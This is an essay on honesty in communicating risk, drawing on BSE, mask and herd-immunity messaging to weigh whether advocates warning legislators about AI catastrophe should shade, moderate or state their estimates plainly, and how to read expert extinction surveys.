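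Forecasts of AI capabilities have been too cautious more often than critics suggest. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence found that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which the median forecast for very hard mathematics problems was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. The median was too low for simple computer tasks (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) and for the cybersecurity test Cybench (62% forecast, 82% actual). Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed predictions about 32 milestones that 352 AI scientists made six years before ChatGPT, and judged them "just right" overall.

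These forecasts count against Ball's claim that most predictions from the field have been wrong, and against the idea that its experts habitually overestimate how fast AI will progress. They cannot show that a catastrophe is likely, because they predicted AI capabilities and many came from people who do not campaign about safety.

The charge could become fairer with time. Coxon said only that humanity might be gone in five years, but if it survives to 2031, many people will remember a failed prediction. An honest adviser faces the same problem, because a 10% risk of catastrophe means a 90% chance that none occurs. Suppose an adviser puts the risk for the next decade at 10%, a sceptic puts it at 1%, and a legislator thinks the two are equally likely to be right. If the decade passes safely, the legislator's confidence in the adviser's figure should fall from 50% to 48% by Bayes' rule. If the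 adviser had said 50%, it would fall to 34%.

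## Learning from public health messages that shaded the truth

The false alarms in the weather studies were mostly honest mistakes. Public health gives better evidence of what happens when officials deliberately adjust a message about risk, because inquiries, released emails and the officials' own explanations show much of what they believed when they spoke. British ministers played down the danger of beef, hoping to prevent panic. American officials played down the value of masks, hoping to protect nurses. Anthony Fauci, hoping to encourage vaccination, played down how many people would have to become immune to COVID-19. These motives were at least as good as the adviser's.

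### British beef

In November 1986 British government vets identified a new, fatal brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. Nobody knew whether people could catch it from beef. A committee under the zoologist Richard Southwood advised ministers in February 1989 that the risk to humans appeared remote, but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong.

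Ministers and officials repeated the conclusion and usually left out the warning. In May 1990, after a cat died of a disease similar to BSE, the agriculture minister John Gummer offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger on camera. In December 1995 Stephen Dorrell, the health secretary, said there was "no conceivable risk" from beef. Less than four months later he told Parliament that ten young people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that the most likely cause was exposure to BSE. The new form has since killed 178 people in Britain.

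An official inquiry under the judge Lord Phillips concluded in October 2000 that "The Government did not lie to the public about BSE", because ministers sincerely believed the risk was remote. It also rejected the common suspicion that the agriculture ministry had favoured farmers over consumers. But it called the campaign of reassurance a mistake. Ministers had been very anxious to prevent an alarmist overreaction, and their reassurances left people feeling betrayed when the news came.

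BBC News' headline, *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE* (2000), was harsher than the inquiry's verdict, but both can be right. People who believe a risk is remote are not lying when they call it remote, but they are misleading the public if they leave out the experts' main reservation so that nobody will worry. Dorrell's phrase is harder to defend, because the government had already recognised a possible risk in 1989, when it banned the use in human food of the cattle offal most likely to carry the infection. Dorrell told the BBC in 2000 that he had made a mistake, but that the scientists had given their advice in good faith. Phillips told the BBC that politicians should make it plain when they are not certain.

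The reassurance also reached people who needed to be worried. The inquiry found that nobody had properly explained to those carrying out and enforcing the precautions that humans might be at risk. In 1995, inspectors on unannounced visits to slaughterhouses found pieces of spinal cord, one of the most infectious tissues, still attached to carcasses that had been passed as fit to eat. Slaughterhouse workers who had heard for years that beef was safe had little reason to be thorough, so the campaign may have increased the danger.

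### Masks

On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. Mediaite's *Dr. Fauci Admits Feds Initially Misled About Face Masks* quotes his claim that masks were "NOT effective" in protecting the general public. The conservative website Townhall (2020) quotes the rest of the tweet, in which Adams warned that a shortage would put health workers and their communities at risk. Many readers wondered why masks that did nothing for them would protect a nurse. Adams didn't offer the possible explanation that nurses spend hours close to infected patients and learn to fit their masks properly.

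Fauci was more careful in an interview that CBS News (2020) published on 8 March. He said there was "no reason to be walking around with a mask", but acknowledged that masks might block some droplets. He said they gave less protection than people thought and might lead wearers to touch their faces more, and that public demand could leave too few masks for those who needed them. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, were giving healthy people much the same advice. On 3 April the CDC reversed its advice and recommended cloth masks in public.

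In June, Fauci explained the original advice by saying that health experts had been concerned because masks were "in very short supply", according to The Hill. When a congressman asked him on 23 June whether he regretted not recommending masks earlier, he replied, "I don't regret that", and explained that officials had not wanted to divert equipment from health workers (Michigan Public, 2020). Critics took these remarks as a confession that he had told a noble lie, and Lepoutre reads the episode similarly.

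Fauci's other explanation was that the evidence had changed. Romper's *Dr. Fauci Says His Initial Stance On Face Masks Was Taken Out* relays an interview in which he mentioned two discoveries. The first was that cloth coverings worked as well as surgical masks for everyday use, so the public could cover their faces without taking surgical masks from hospitals. The second was that about 40% to 45% of infections caused no symptoms, so people could not know whether they were a danger to others.

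A private email of his supports this. On 5 February 2020 he replied to Sylvia Burwell, a former US health secretary who had asked whether to take a mask on a trip. He told her that masks were mainly for infected people, that the kind sold in drugstores did little to keep the virus out, and that he did not recommend wearing one. He had no obvious reason to deceive her, and the email became public only in 2021, after journalists filed a freedom-of-information request.

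Fauci therefore probably believed what he said on television in March, and he mentioned the shortage in the same interview, so "noble lie" is too strong a term. It is fairer to say that officials, Adams more than Fauci, shaded the truth by letting their worry about supplies turn thin evidence into a flat statement that masks did not work. They seem to have gained little from it. Eight days after the tweet, CBS reported that mask prices were surging and that the largest American manufacturer was struggling to meet demand, so the tweet had evidently not ended the rush.

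Officials could have said that masks might help a little, that nurses needed them far more, and that a scarf would do for now. Some people would still have hoarded masks, but officials would not have had to explain in April why they were recommending masks after saying they did not work.

### The herd immunity threshold

A disease starts to die out when each infected person infects, on average, fewer than one other. If each case would infect three people in a population with no immunity, two of those three must be immune before the outbreak shrinks, so the herd immunity threshold is about 67%. In general, if each case would infect R people, the threshold is 1 − 1/R. A more contagious virus therefore has a higher threshold, and each of Fauci's estimates of the threshold implies a value of R.

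| When | Fauci's estimate of the threshold | People each case would have to infect |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the pandemic | 60–70% | 2.5–3.3 |
| About November 2020 | 70–75% | 3.3–4 |
| Mid-December 2020 | 75–85% | 4–6.7 |
| What he said he believed in late December | 70–90% | 3.3–10 |

McNeil (2020) asked Fauci about this rise for the New York Times, in an article reprinted by the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald as *How much herd immunity is enough*. Fauci acknowledged that he had been raising the figure deliberately, partly because of new science and partly because he felt the country was ready to hear what he really thought. When polls suggested that only about half of Americans would take a vaccine, he had said 70% to 75%. When newer polls put the share of willing Americans at 60% or higher, he decided he could "nudge this up a bit" and began saying 80% and 85%. He thought the true figure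 was between 70% and 90% but added, "I'm not going to say 90 per cent", because that might discourage people.

The scientific reason was sound. Early estimates came from outbreaks in China and Italy, where researchers had at first undercounted infections, and the virus was becoming more contagious. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and Fauci's own adviser David Morens agreed that the herd immunity threshold might be 85% or higher, though Lipsitch called this a "guesstimate". But the threshold does not depend on how many people tell a pollster that they want a vaccine. By letting the polls influence his figure, Fauci gave the public an estimate that partly reflected their own attitudes to vaccination.

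All the figures Fauci gave in November and December fell within the range he later said he believed, so it is hard to call any of them a lie. Choosing the lower end to keep people hopeful was shading, and of the three cases it comes closest to what the adviser is tempted to do. But the distortion was much smaller, since the middle of "70 to 75" is about eight points below the middle of Fauci's range, while the adviser would add 40 points to a figure of 10.

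Fauci also had little evidence that a higher figure would put people off vaccines, and it might have persuaded some that every vaccination counted. Others found honest ways to be encouraging. Katherine O'Brien, the WHO's director of immunisation, declined to give a number and said that officials should admit they did not know. Lipsitch pointed out that vaccinating most of the people at high risk would make COVID-19 a milder disease well before the virus stopped spreading. Fauci also had a hopeful message that did not need a low threshold. Harvard Gazette's *Fauci says herd immunity possible by fall, ‘normality’ by end of 2021* (2020) quotes him describing how life could be close to normal within a year if 75% to 80% of people took the vaccine.

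Three days after McNeil's article appeared, Senator Marco Rubio accused Fauci of lying about masks and now distorting the vaccination figure. Fauci's admission about the figure had made the worst interpretation of his earlier admission about masks more believable. The figure later became outdated as immunity faded and new variants infected people who had already recovered. In 2022, Morens, Fauci and a colleague argued in a medical journal that the classical idea of herd immunity might not apply to COVID-19.

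### Advisers who wanted people more afraid

Officials can also err in the other direction. The day before Britain's first lockdown, a group of behavioural scientists called SPI-B completed a paper for SAGE, the government's emergency scientific committee. *Options for increasing adherence to social distancing measures, 22 March 2020* warned that many people did not feel personally threatened enough, possibly because few people in their age group were dying. It proposed raising "the perceived level of personal threat" among the complacent through "hard-hitting emotional messaging". The advisers added that such messages work only if they also tell people what they can do, which research on fear appeals supports.

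A plan to frighten people can be honest, because someone who wrongly believes the danger is close to zero should be more worried. The advisers cited evidence from Hong Kong that people who understood the risk well were more likely to keep their distance. But they did not say in the paper what a young person's risk was or how far young people underestimated it. Six days earlier, modellers at Imperial College London had estimated the chance of death after infection at 0.03% for people in their twenties and 9.3% for those aged 80 or over. People in their twenties who felt fairly safe were largely right about their own risk. Their good reason to stay at home was mainly that they might infect somebody else.

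The advisers suggested that message too. They rated each of their ten options on six criteria, and gave the appeal to fear and the appeal to responsibility the same ratings for acceptability, practicality, effectiveness, cost and fairness. The ratings differed only for side effects, which the advisers thought could be negative for fear and positive for responsibility. By their own ratings, the appeal to responsibility should work just as well, and it did not depend on making anyone feel more threatened than they were.

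They wrote the paper in haste and warned that it had received only limited scrutiny. Two members drafted it and nine commented. The copy that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released as *Evaluation of options for increasing social distancing* (2023) has a notice telling readers not to share it beyond the government and SAGE. Bok's publicity test would naturally apply to a proposal to frighten the public for its own good, but the public was not going to see this one in time. But earlier that month, the same group, SPI-B, had recommended transparency in *Role of behavioural science in the coronavirus outbreak* and said that officials should treat people as capable of making their own decisions.

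Nobody can say how much the proposal achieved. SPI-B's *Easing restrictions on activity and social distancing* (2020) reports that people were largely following the rules by 1 April, but by then the government had made staying at home compulsory. The idea persisted. In December 2020 the health secretary, Matt Hancock, told an adviser in a private message that they would "frighten the pants off everyone" with the new variant. The variant was more contagious, so he may not have intended to say anything false. But when a newspaper published the message in 2023, it made it easy for critics to claim that all the official warnings had been for show.

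### Stating drawbacks and doubts openly

Officials in these cases assumed that they would lose something by being candid. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*. More than 13,000 Americans and Danes read either vague reassurance about a vaccine, clear information about its good features, or clear information about its drawbacks.

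Openness about the drawbacks did make people less willing to take the vaccine, so the officials' fear has some basis. But openness also increased trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to take the vaccine, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. Readers seem to have noticed the vagueness and wondered about the reason for it. The experiment measured opinions right after people read a short text, so it cannot show whether the extra trust would last until the next vaccine. The fall in willingness is also not entirely bad, since some people may reasonably decline a vaccine with real drawbacks.

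Disclosing uncertainty seems to harm trust even less than disclosing drawbacks. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and global warming, with or without a statement that the figures were uncertain. A numerical range made people see the figure as less certain but barely reduced their trust in it or in its source. A warning in words alone that the true figure might be higher or lower reduced trust slightly more. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people in several countries. A range slightly lowered trust in the number and made no difference to trust in the source.

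Fauci could therefore probably have said "70% to 90%" from the beginning without losing much credibility. Likewise, an adviser should do better by giving a range around 10% than by saying only that the matter is very uncertain.

In another experiment, reported in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) gave British participants either a persuasive text or a balanced one that set out risks, benefits and gaps in the evidence. For COVID-19 vaccines, the two texts did equally well on trust and on willingness to be vaccinated. For nuclear power, people trusted the balanced text more but were more likely to vote for new power stations after reading the persuasive one. The persuasive text was selective rather than false, and the vote was hypothetical, but this is the best experimental evidence here for the adviser's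 suspicion that balanced messages can win less support.

### Whether these episodes reduced trust

Americans trust scientists less than they did when the pandemic began. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 84% that November and 73% in October 2023, then rose to 76% a year later. Critics often blame mask advice and Fauci's changing estimates for the decline, but these surveys cannot show what caused it.

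The timing doesn't settle whether Fauci's admissions lowered confidence. He gave his explanation about mask supplies in June 2020, and confidence had fallen by only three points by November. Most of the decline came after he explained his herd immunity figures, but so did vaccine mandates, new variants, disputes over closed schools and a change of president. Confidence also fell much further among Republicans, from 85% to 61% between April 2020 and October 2023, than among Democrats, from 91% to 86%, though both had the chance to hear the same admissions. Republicans may have minded the shading more, or they may have already disliked Fauci.

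Asking people why they distrust health agencies helps a little. SteelFisher and colleagues (2023) surveyed 4,208 American adults in February 2022 about public health agencies. Those with little trust mainly said that politics had influenced the agencies' recommendations and that the recommendations were inconsistent. The reversal on masks must have contributed to the second complaint. But honest officials would also have changed their advice in April 2020 as the evidence changed, and a survey cannot separate the trust lost by shading the truth from the trust lost by publicly updating advice.

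The British case has a similar problem. The Phillips inquiry concluded that BSE had damaged public confidence, and its account of why people felt betrayed is convincing. But a government that announces that beef has probably been killing people will lose some trust whatever it said before. Researchers could get closer to an answer by asking the same people about their trust before and after an admission, and recording who had heard about it.

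### How far the lessons apply to AI

Health officials usually found out whether they were wrong. The reversal on masks took less than four weeks and the news about beef took about nine years, but in both cases the speakers were still alive to answer for what they had said. Advisers on AI cannot expect later events to show whether they were wrong, so one who exaggerates may never find out whether even their honest estimate of 10% was too high.

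The health messages also rested on more settled science than warnings about AI do. Epidemiologists agreed on the formula for herd immunity and disagreed only about the number to put into it, which kept Fauci's range to 20 percentage points. No accepted formula gives the probability of an AI catastrophe, and researchers' estimates are much further apart, so a shaded figure is far harder to spot. Health officials could plausibly claim to know better than the public, but AI advisers have much less knowledge to justify managing what a legislator believes.

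Few people who warn about AI have the authority of a health secretary or of Fauci, so an adviser's lie will probably do less damage than an official one, and also achieve less. The lesson of BSE applies more directly to governments. Many of them promote their AI industries while also being responsible for public safety, as the British agriculture ministry did with farming. If a minister says there is no conceivable risk from AI, the engineers and inspectors whose job is to keep it safe may become less careful, as the slaughterhouses did.

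In the pandemic, officials addressed the same public almost every day and asked it to do new and sometimes opposite things. Requests to legislators about AI come less often, but they may continue for decades, and an honest estimate of the risk will rise and fall as the systems and safeguards change. Fauci had good scientific reasons to raise his estimate of the herd immunity threshold, but after he mentioned the polls, nobody could tell how much of the increase was science. The adviser would have the same problem. Suppose he told a legislator 50% when he believed 10%, and new evidence then justified 20%. If he reported the new estimate honestly, the legislator would think the danger had fallen when it had doubled.

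## Choosing between blunt and moderate warnings about AI

Outsiders mostly accuse people who warn about AI of exaggerating, but these people often accuse one another of saying too little. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone may talk to a minister only about fraud or faulty software, because those subjects sound respectable and the minister will agree to meet again. In a milder case, an adviser might be tempted to understate the risk to a sceptical legislator by calling it "small but worth watching".

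### The case for saying it plainly

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the British non-profit ControlAI condemned this habit in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). "Lying" is usually too strong a word, since a campaigner who wants a halt to the most powerful AI but asks only for better testing is at worst misleading the listener. But the request also discourages other campaigners from asking for a halt. A minister who meets ten worried experts and is asked only for testing will assume that hardly anybody wants a halt, and each expert can then cite the lack of support as a reason not to mention it.

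Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued in 2025 that moderating warnings about AI often fails even as a tactic. He thinks listeners notice when speakers seem ashamed of their views, and treat the views as shameful too. He describes a dinner at which he urged the other guests to speak frankly to an elected official. Their boldest warning was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that AI might improve itself and wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

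*Deep Honesty* suggests why cautious speakers rarely notice this problem. Capable listeners are good at spotting an insincere pitch but gain nothing by pointing it out, so the speaker loses them without learning why.

Soares calls his alternative "courage", meaning that speakers plainly name the danger they actually fear. They can do so politely and without claiming to be certain. His best evidence is the response to the book, whose title is a very blunt warning. He recalls asking seven national security professionals for comments before publication. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they didn't have time.

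This is encouraging, but it comes from an author promoting his book, and praising a book is less risky than voting for a law. Most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book privately would not endorse it in public. They evidently still thought agreeing openly would hurt them, as the moderates had warned.

### California's vetoed bill

Soares has a long-running disagreement with a friend who helped draft SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Soares had advised the drafters to talk explicitly about extinction and propose tougher rules. He thinks the bill did little more than require annual safety reports, and that people who really expected everyone to die would ask for more. He cites remarks by Senator Ted Cruz and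 J.D. Vance, who said that AI regulation would help China or protect established companies from newcomers. He thinks these remarks show that politicians saw the issue as an ordinary dispute over industry regulation. His friend concluded instead that a slightly milder bill might have become law.

One vetoed bill cannot show what would have happened to a tougher or milder one, and Soares acknowledges that the episode fits both views. He also recalls thinking that his version would be less likely to pass but better for public debate. The lower chance of passing is a serious drawback if the milder bill would have done some good. A critic asked him whose mind a tougher bill would have changed, when AI companies and investors were already lobbying against the milder one.

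Soares and his friend may each have been right at different times. One participant in the debate credits the warmer reception in Washington almost entirely to improvements in AI. Another remembers fierce resistance to including the word "extinction" in a report written mostly in 2023, and thinks such caution was no longer necessary by 2025.

### What British lawmakers were willing to hear

In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), Alfour describes a larger test of bluntness. Policy experts had warned ControlAI that it could not talk to politicians about extinction or binding regulation, and some recommended focusing on current issues. ControlAI ignored this advice. In little more than a year, it briefed over 150 British lawmakers on extinction risk, and 112 lawmakers backed its campaign. Alfour concludes that persuading politicians is the easy part because most had never heard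 the argument. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) also points to low awareness, claiming that most people who enforce AI policy do not believe the problem exists.

One critic counted the supporters and found that only 35 were among the 650 members of the House of Commons. The rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Welsh, Scottish and Northern Irish assemblies. The critic then searched online for five of the 35 and found that only one, Ben Lake, had spoken about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Lake's speech relied heavily on experiments by Apollo, an organisation that tests AI systems, although Alfour lists such testing among the ways people avoid talking about extinction. Alfour pointed out that the Lords had held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. The critic replied that the Lords has little power and debates several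 subjects a day.

The 112 supporters are good evidence against the claim that politicians cannot bear to hear about extinction. They do not show that blunt briefings do more for safety than moderate ones, because nobody compared them with similar lawmakers who were given a moderate briefing. Lawmakers who accept a meeting after an unsolicited email may also be unusually receptive. Another reader doubted that persuasion is as easy as Alfour thinks. Information may be enough to get a signature on a statement, but a law that stops companies from making a lot of money requires legislators who are really convinced.

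### The case for moderation

Some people moderate their warnings for better reasons than fear, such as the public's limited attention. People who are half listening miss qualifications, so they may hear "we don't know if human-level AI is near, but it could be" as "we don't know". One advocate has argued that if there is room for only one short message, it should be that human-level AI is near. Others answered that the careful sentence is short enough, and they are right. Lack of time justifies leaving things out, but not presenting a possibility as a fact.

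Another supporter of the cause proposed first frightening the public with an exaggerated message, then adding the qualifications once people are engaged. The second step would have to start by correcting the exaggeration, and Fauci's experience with the herd immunity threshold suggests how badly that can go.

A better argument for moderate warnings is that people often accept unfamiliar ideas in steps, and a speaker who opens with the most extreme one may not get a chance to explain the rest. One sympathiser begged the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the non-profit where Soares and Yudkowsky work, not to emphasise a probability of doom above 99.9%, because the figure sounds crazy and takes a long time to defend. The institute could follow this advice honestly as long as it gave the figure to anyone who asked. But the later steps may never come, because there is always some reason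 to wait for a better moment. Alfour complains that the movement is already ten years late in informing the public.

Moderation can also help build a coalition. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) discusses a violent attack motivated by writings about AI doom. It suggests that such an attack may have been foreseeable once technical people sounded the alarm without first building a broad movement to turn fear and anger into political action. One attack is weak evidence for this, but the general point is reasonable. Parents and workers can support restrictions on AI for their own reasons, without anyone pretending to agree about extinction. Messages about jobs and children also did better than messages about extinction in the survey by the Seismic Foundation and its partners.

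Some speakers sound moderate simply because their views are moderate. Soares wants worried people to stop quibbling over whether the risk is 25% or 90% and say that the race to superintelligence is reckless and should stop. One participant replied that someone who puts the risk at 25% cannot honestly demand a stop without saying what kind, because a movement to stop AI could make many possible futures much worse. They compared this to Iranians who confidently demanded an end to the Shah's rule without knowing what would replace it. The adviser, who puts the risk at 10%, has even more reason to be specific. But people with such doubts often forget to mention that they would prefer nobody to build superintelligence at all, and that omission can also mislead.

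### When a nearer harm is a pretext

Speakers who talk about a nearer harm are being honest if they care about it for its own sake, but not if they use it as a pretext to win support for something else. One test is whether an adviser who argues for a law against AI fraud would still want that law if the risk of catastrophe disappeared. An adviser who would dread being asked "Is this your main concern?" is also probably hiding something.

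ControlAI's history shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge a campaign's honesty. Before it focused on extinction, ControlAI campaigned against deepfakes, realistic fake images, recordings and videos of people. In the 2026 argument over Alfour's essay, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called that campaign misleading. He said it made deepfakes look like a much bigger problem than they are, chose statistics selectively and relied on "vibes" instead of arguments. He also suspected that ControlAI's real aim had been to slow AI down.

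Alfour replied that a web page for the general public is not written like a forum post, and that a linked report contained the detailed arguments. The page made definite claims, for example that anyone with internet access can make a deepfake from a single photo or ten seconds of speech. He asked Habryka which words exaggerated the problem, and by how much. He added that most people would consider pornographic deepfakes a moral priority, especially if there were no extinction risk.

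This answers the complaint that the campaign had no arguments, but it describes the public's motives rather than ControlAI's. Alfour himself now groups the deepfake campaign with the evasions he condemns, and says ControlAI ran such short campaigns to get its funding started. That does not prove bad faith, because people can sincerely oppose deepfakes and later decide they should have spent the time on something more important.

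Blunt campaigns can be impressionistic too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI works with YouTube creators on videos with titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The videos on ControlAI's own channel received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration received 1.6 million. The word "could" keeps the title from being false, but a viewer might easily conclude that the danger is immediate. A critic of another AI risk video objected that it attributed a "70% chance of extinction" to two chatbots, which were never designed to calculate such a figure. The critic added that LessWrong readers had only praised the video, but would have attacked an equally slanted one on the other side.

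### Being honest about when one would lie

In *Meta-Honesty*, Yudkowsky (2018) looked for a standard of honesty that people could keep. He had long tried never to say anything literally false. But he would lie to Nazis about Jews hidden in his attic, so he could not promise never to lie. Refusing to answer protects a secret only if the person always refuses to discuss that subject, such as whether a submarine carries nuclear weapons. If he refused to say where he was last night only when he had been hiding a fugitive, the refusal would reveal the secret.

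Yudkowsky's proposed rule is to avoid lying when an unusually honest person wouldn't lie, and to be completely honest with anyone who asks when one would lie. In return, questioners must ask only about hypothetical cases and not try to uncover secrets. Suppose Yudkowsky tells a friend that he spent last night at home. The friend can find out that he would lie to protect a fugitive, but that he would openly refuse to answer rather than lie about a secret date. The friend can therefore rule out that he was on a secret date, but not that he was protecting a fugitive.

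Yudkowsky insists that the rule does not permit people to lie just because they admit to being liars. They must be willing to publicly defend every lie as one that even an unusually honest person should tell. This requirement is close to Bok's publicity test, and the adviser's 50% fails it too. If a legislator asked, "Would you ever inflate a risk to get a bill passed?", an adviser who followed the rule would have to say yes, and the legislator would then ignore the 50%.

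Yudkowsky worried that the rule was too subtle and that people would remember only the permission to lie. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* (2019) also doubts the value of his older habit of checking whether each sentence is literally true, because words are so ambiguous that the check may achieve little. The adviser's "Many experts say 50%" would pass that check and still mislead.

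Yudkowsky thinks AI will probably kill everyone, but he argues against desperate measures. The Alignment Forum's entry on *Ethical Injunctions* explains the idea behind his position, which is that people need some rules they will keep even when breaking them seems right, as protection against their own cleverness. Its example is a rule against robbing banks, even for a good cause. In an essay also called *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky compares believing a comforting falsehood to a bet that usually wins but occasionally ends in an unforeseen disaster. Winning once or twice encourages people to bet again, until one loss wipes out all the gains. He was writing about self-deception, but an adviser who gets away with one inflated figure will feel the same encouragement.

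On April Fools' Day in 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was very unlikely to survive, and considered whether to lie, either to keep people calm or to raise money. He rejected this partly because a lie would almost certainly not save the world, so the liar would give up honesty for nothing. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he wrote. This argument works only for a pessimist, because someone who thinks the odds are about even might believe that a lie could change the outcome.

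His other argument, that lying would destroy trust in good people, does not depend on pessimism. If a real chance to prevent the catastrophe appeared, those people would need others to believe them quickly.

### Whether the movement is as honest as it thinks

Many people in AI safety are proud of their honesty. In a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, one of them praised the community's high standards of integrity, and another replied that its integrity was not particularly high. Someone then asked the critic to compare the community with nine other groups, including political parties, religions and large corporations. The critic thought outsiders had more reason to fear deliberate deception from AI safety people than from any of the other groups except AI companies and the US military. The critic argued that people in AI safety are unusually capable and that many of them think good consequences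 justify a great deal, so they make elaborate plans to change what others believe.

A participant with ten years in the community said they had never seen such deception. Their organisation planned its messages carefully and tested them on volunteers, but it was strict about stating its real beliefs and doubts. The critic answered that most people plan their messages without being so strict, and cited FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder funded AI safety work and defrauded his customers. The participant objected that FTX was an extreme case and not evidence that deception was routine. The critic agreed that the examples did not establish how common it was.

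Another participant thought self-deception was the bigger problem. When people notice that a claim helps their cause, they question it less and gradually come to believe it. This is plausible, and it would produce exaggerations that are not lies.

Nobody in the discussion had figures, so the ranking is only one insider's impression. It also depends on who belongs to the community, and the critic estimated that about half its members work for AI companies. But the participant who defended the community described a habit any advocate could adopt. When they hear an argument against AI, they ask whether a similar argument about social media would have convinced them to shut social media down. If so, the argument may prove too much.

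### Before a sceptical legislator

Suppose the legislator who asks for the figure thinks talk of extinction is science fiction. The adviser has already ruled out 50%, but can still choose what to emphasise.

| What the adviser does | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the 10% and spends the meeting on catastrophe | The legislator learns what the adviser really fears and can question it | A sceptic may stop listening |
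| Gives the 10%, then turns to nearer harms that the bill would reduce | A sceptic can support the bill without accepting the figure | The legislator may drop the parts of the bill aimed at catastrophe |
| Openly declines to give a figure and discusses nearer harms | The refusal deceives nobody, and the meeting continues | The adviser looks evasive and withholds the estimate the legislator wanted |
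| Calls the risk "small but worth watching" | The adviser seems sensible and keeps access | The legislator will probably imagine something far below 10% |

If the bill would also reduce nearer harms that the adviser cares about, the adviser should probably give the 10% estimate and then turn to those harms. The adviser could say, "I put it at about one in ten. You may think that is far too high, but this bill would also make it harder to use AI for fraud." If the bill deals only with catastrophe, talking about fraud would be a pretext, and the adviser should spend the time explaining the 10% estimate. In either case, if the legislator asks what worries the adviser most, the adviser should say it is the catastrophe.

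## Stating the evidence and the odds without distortion

An adviser who gives an honest estimate of 10% can still leave the legislator with a false belief. The legislator may take the figure to mean "probably fine", assume that somebody has measured it, or think it refers to the next year or two. A short check catches most of these errors, and researchers writing summaries or campaigners writing leaflets can use it too.

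1. Write down your own estimate and its basis. Say what event it covers, by what date, and whether it comes from data, other people's forecasts or your own judgement.
2. Write down what the audience will believe after hearing the wording you plan to use. It helps to have someone outside the field read it once and tell you what they learned.
3. Compare the two.
4. Change the wording and repeat until they match.

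The check is about what the audience believes, so the adviser should stop adjusting the wording once the legislator understands the estimate, even if the legislator still plans to vote no. Further changes made to win the vote would shade the estimate.

The first step often reveals a gap in the estimate, such as a missing time period. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, sees at least a 10% chance that AI leads to human extinction. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports an Anthropic safety researcher's estimate of more than 10% within ten years. Suppose the adviser's 10% covers the period up to 2100. If the risk were spread evenly over the years, that would be about 0.14% a year, while 10% within ten years would be about 1%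 a year. The second yearly risk is about seven times the first, but a legislator who hears "10%" from both speakers will think they agree.

### "Half of AI researchers"

Since 2023, people who warn about AI have often said that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction. The claim comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Her team contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) answered at least some of the questions.

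Two of the results could be the source of the claim. One question was about the long-run effects of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. In response, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome. That is nearly half, but some of them may have had a disaster other than extinction in mind.

The other, more specific question concerned the chance that human inability to control AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10%, so at least half the answers were 10% or higher. But only 162 people answered, fewer than 4% of those the team had contacted. Another 149 people answered a broader version about AI advances in general, and their median was 5%.

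These two medians are inconsistent, because extinction through losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. AI Impacts suggests that the difference could be noise or could reflect people's tendency to find a detailed story more probable than a vague one. Noise is quite possible, since in a random sample of 162 the share giving at least 10% could easily be off by several percentage points. A speaker who quotes the 10% median without the 5% one is picking the more alarming of two similar results.

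Some critics have also misread the survey, concluding from the small number of answers to the extinction questions that about four in five respondents had skipped them. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains that each person sees a random selection of questions so that the survey can cover more topics. In the 2023 survey, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

### What the larger surveys support

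For the 2023 survey, Grace's team wrote to around 20,000 researchers and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports medians for three versions of the extinction question, with 5% for AI advances in general, 10% for human inability to control AI, and 5% for the next 100 years. In the published version, Grace and colleagues (2025) report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question, so "half" was the top of the range.

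The 85% who did not reply may have been less worried. In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano noted that if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, a worried share of 40% among respondents would correspond to only about 20% among everyone invited. Grace answers in the FAQ that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that respondents who had given the subject little thought had the same 5% median as the rest. She also found that researchers who had studied in Asia were less likely to reply and gave higher estimates of the risk, which would bias the result downward. Her answer deals well with the suspicion that AI safety enthusiasts produced the result, but it cannot rule out every difference between respondents and non-respondents.

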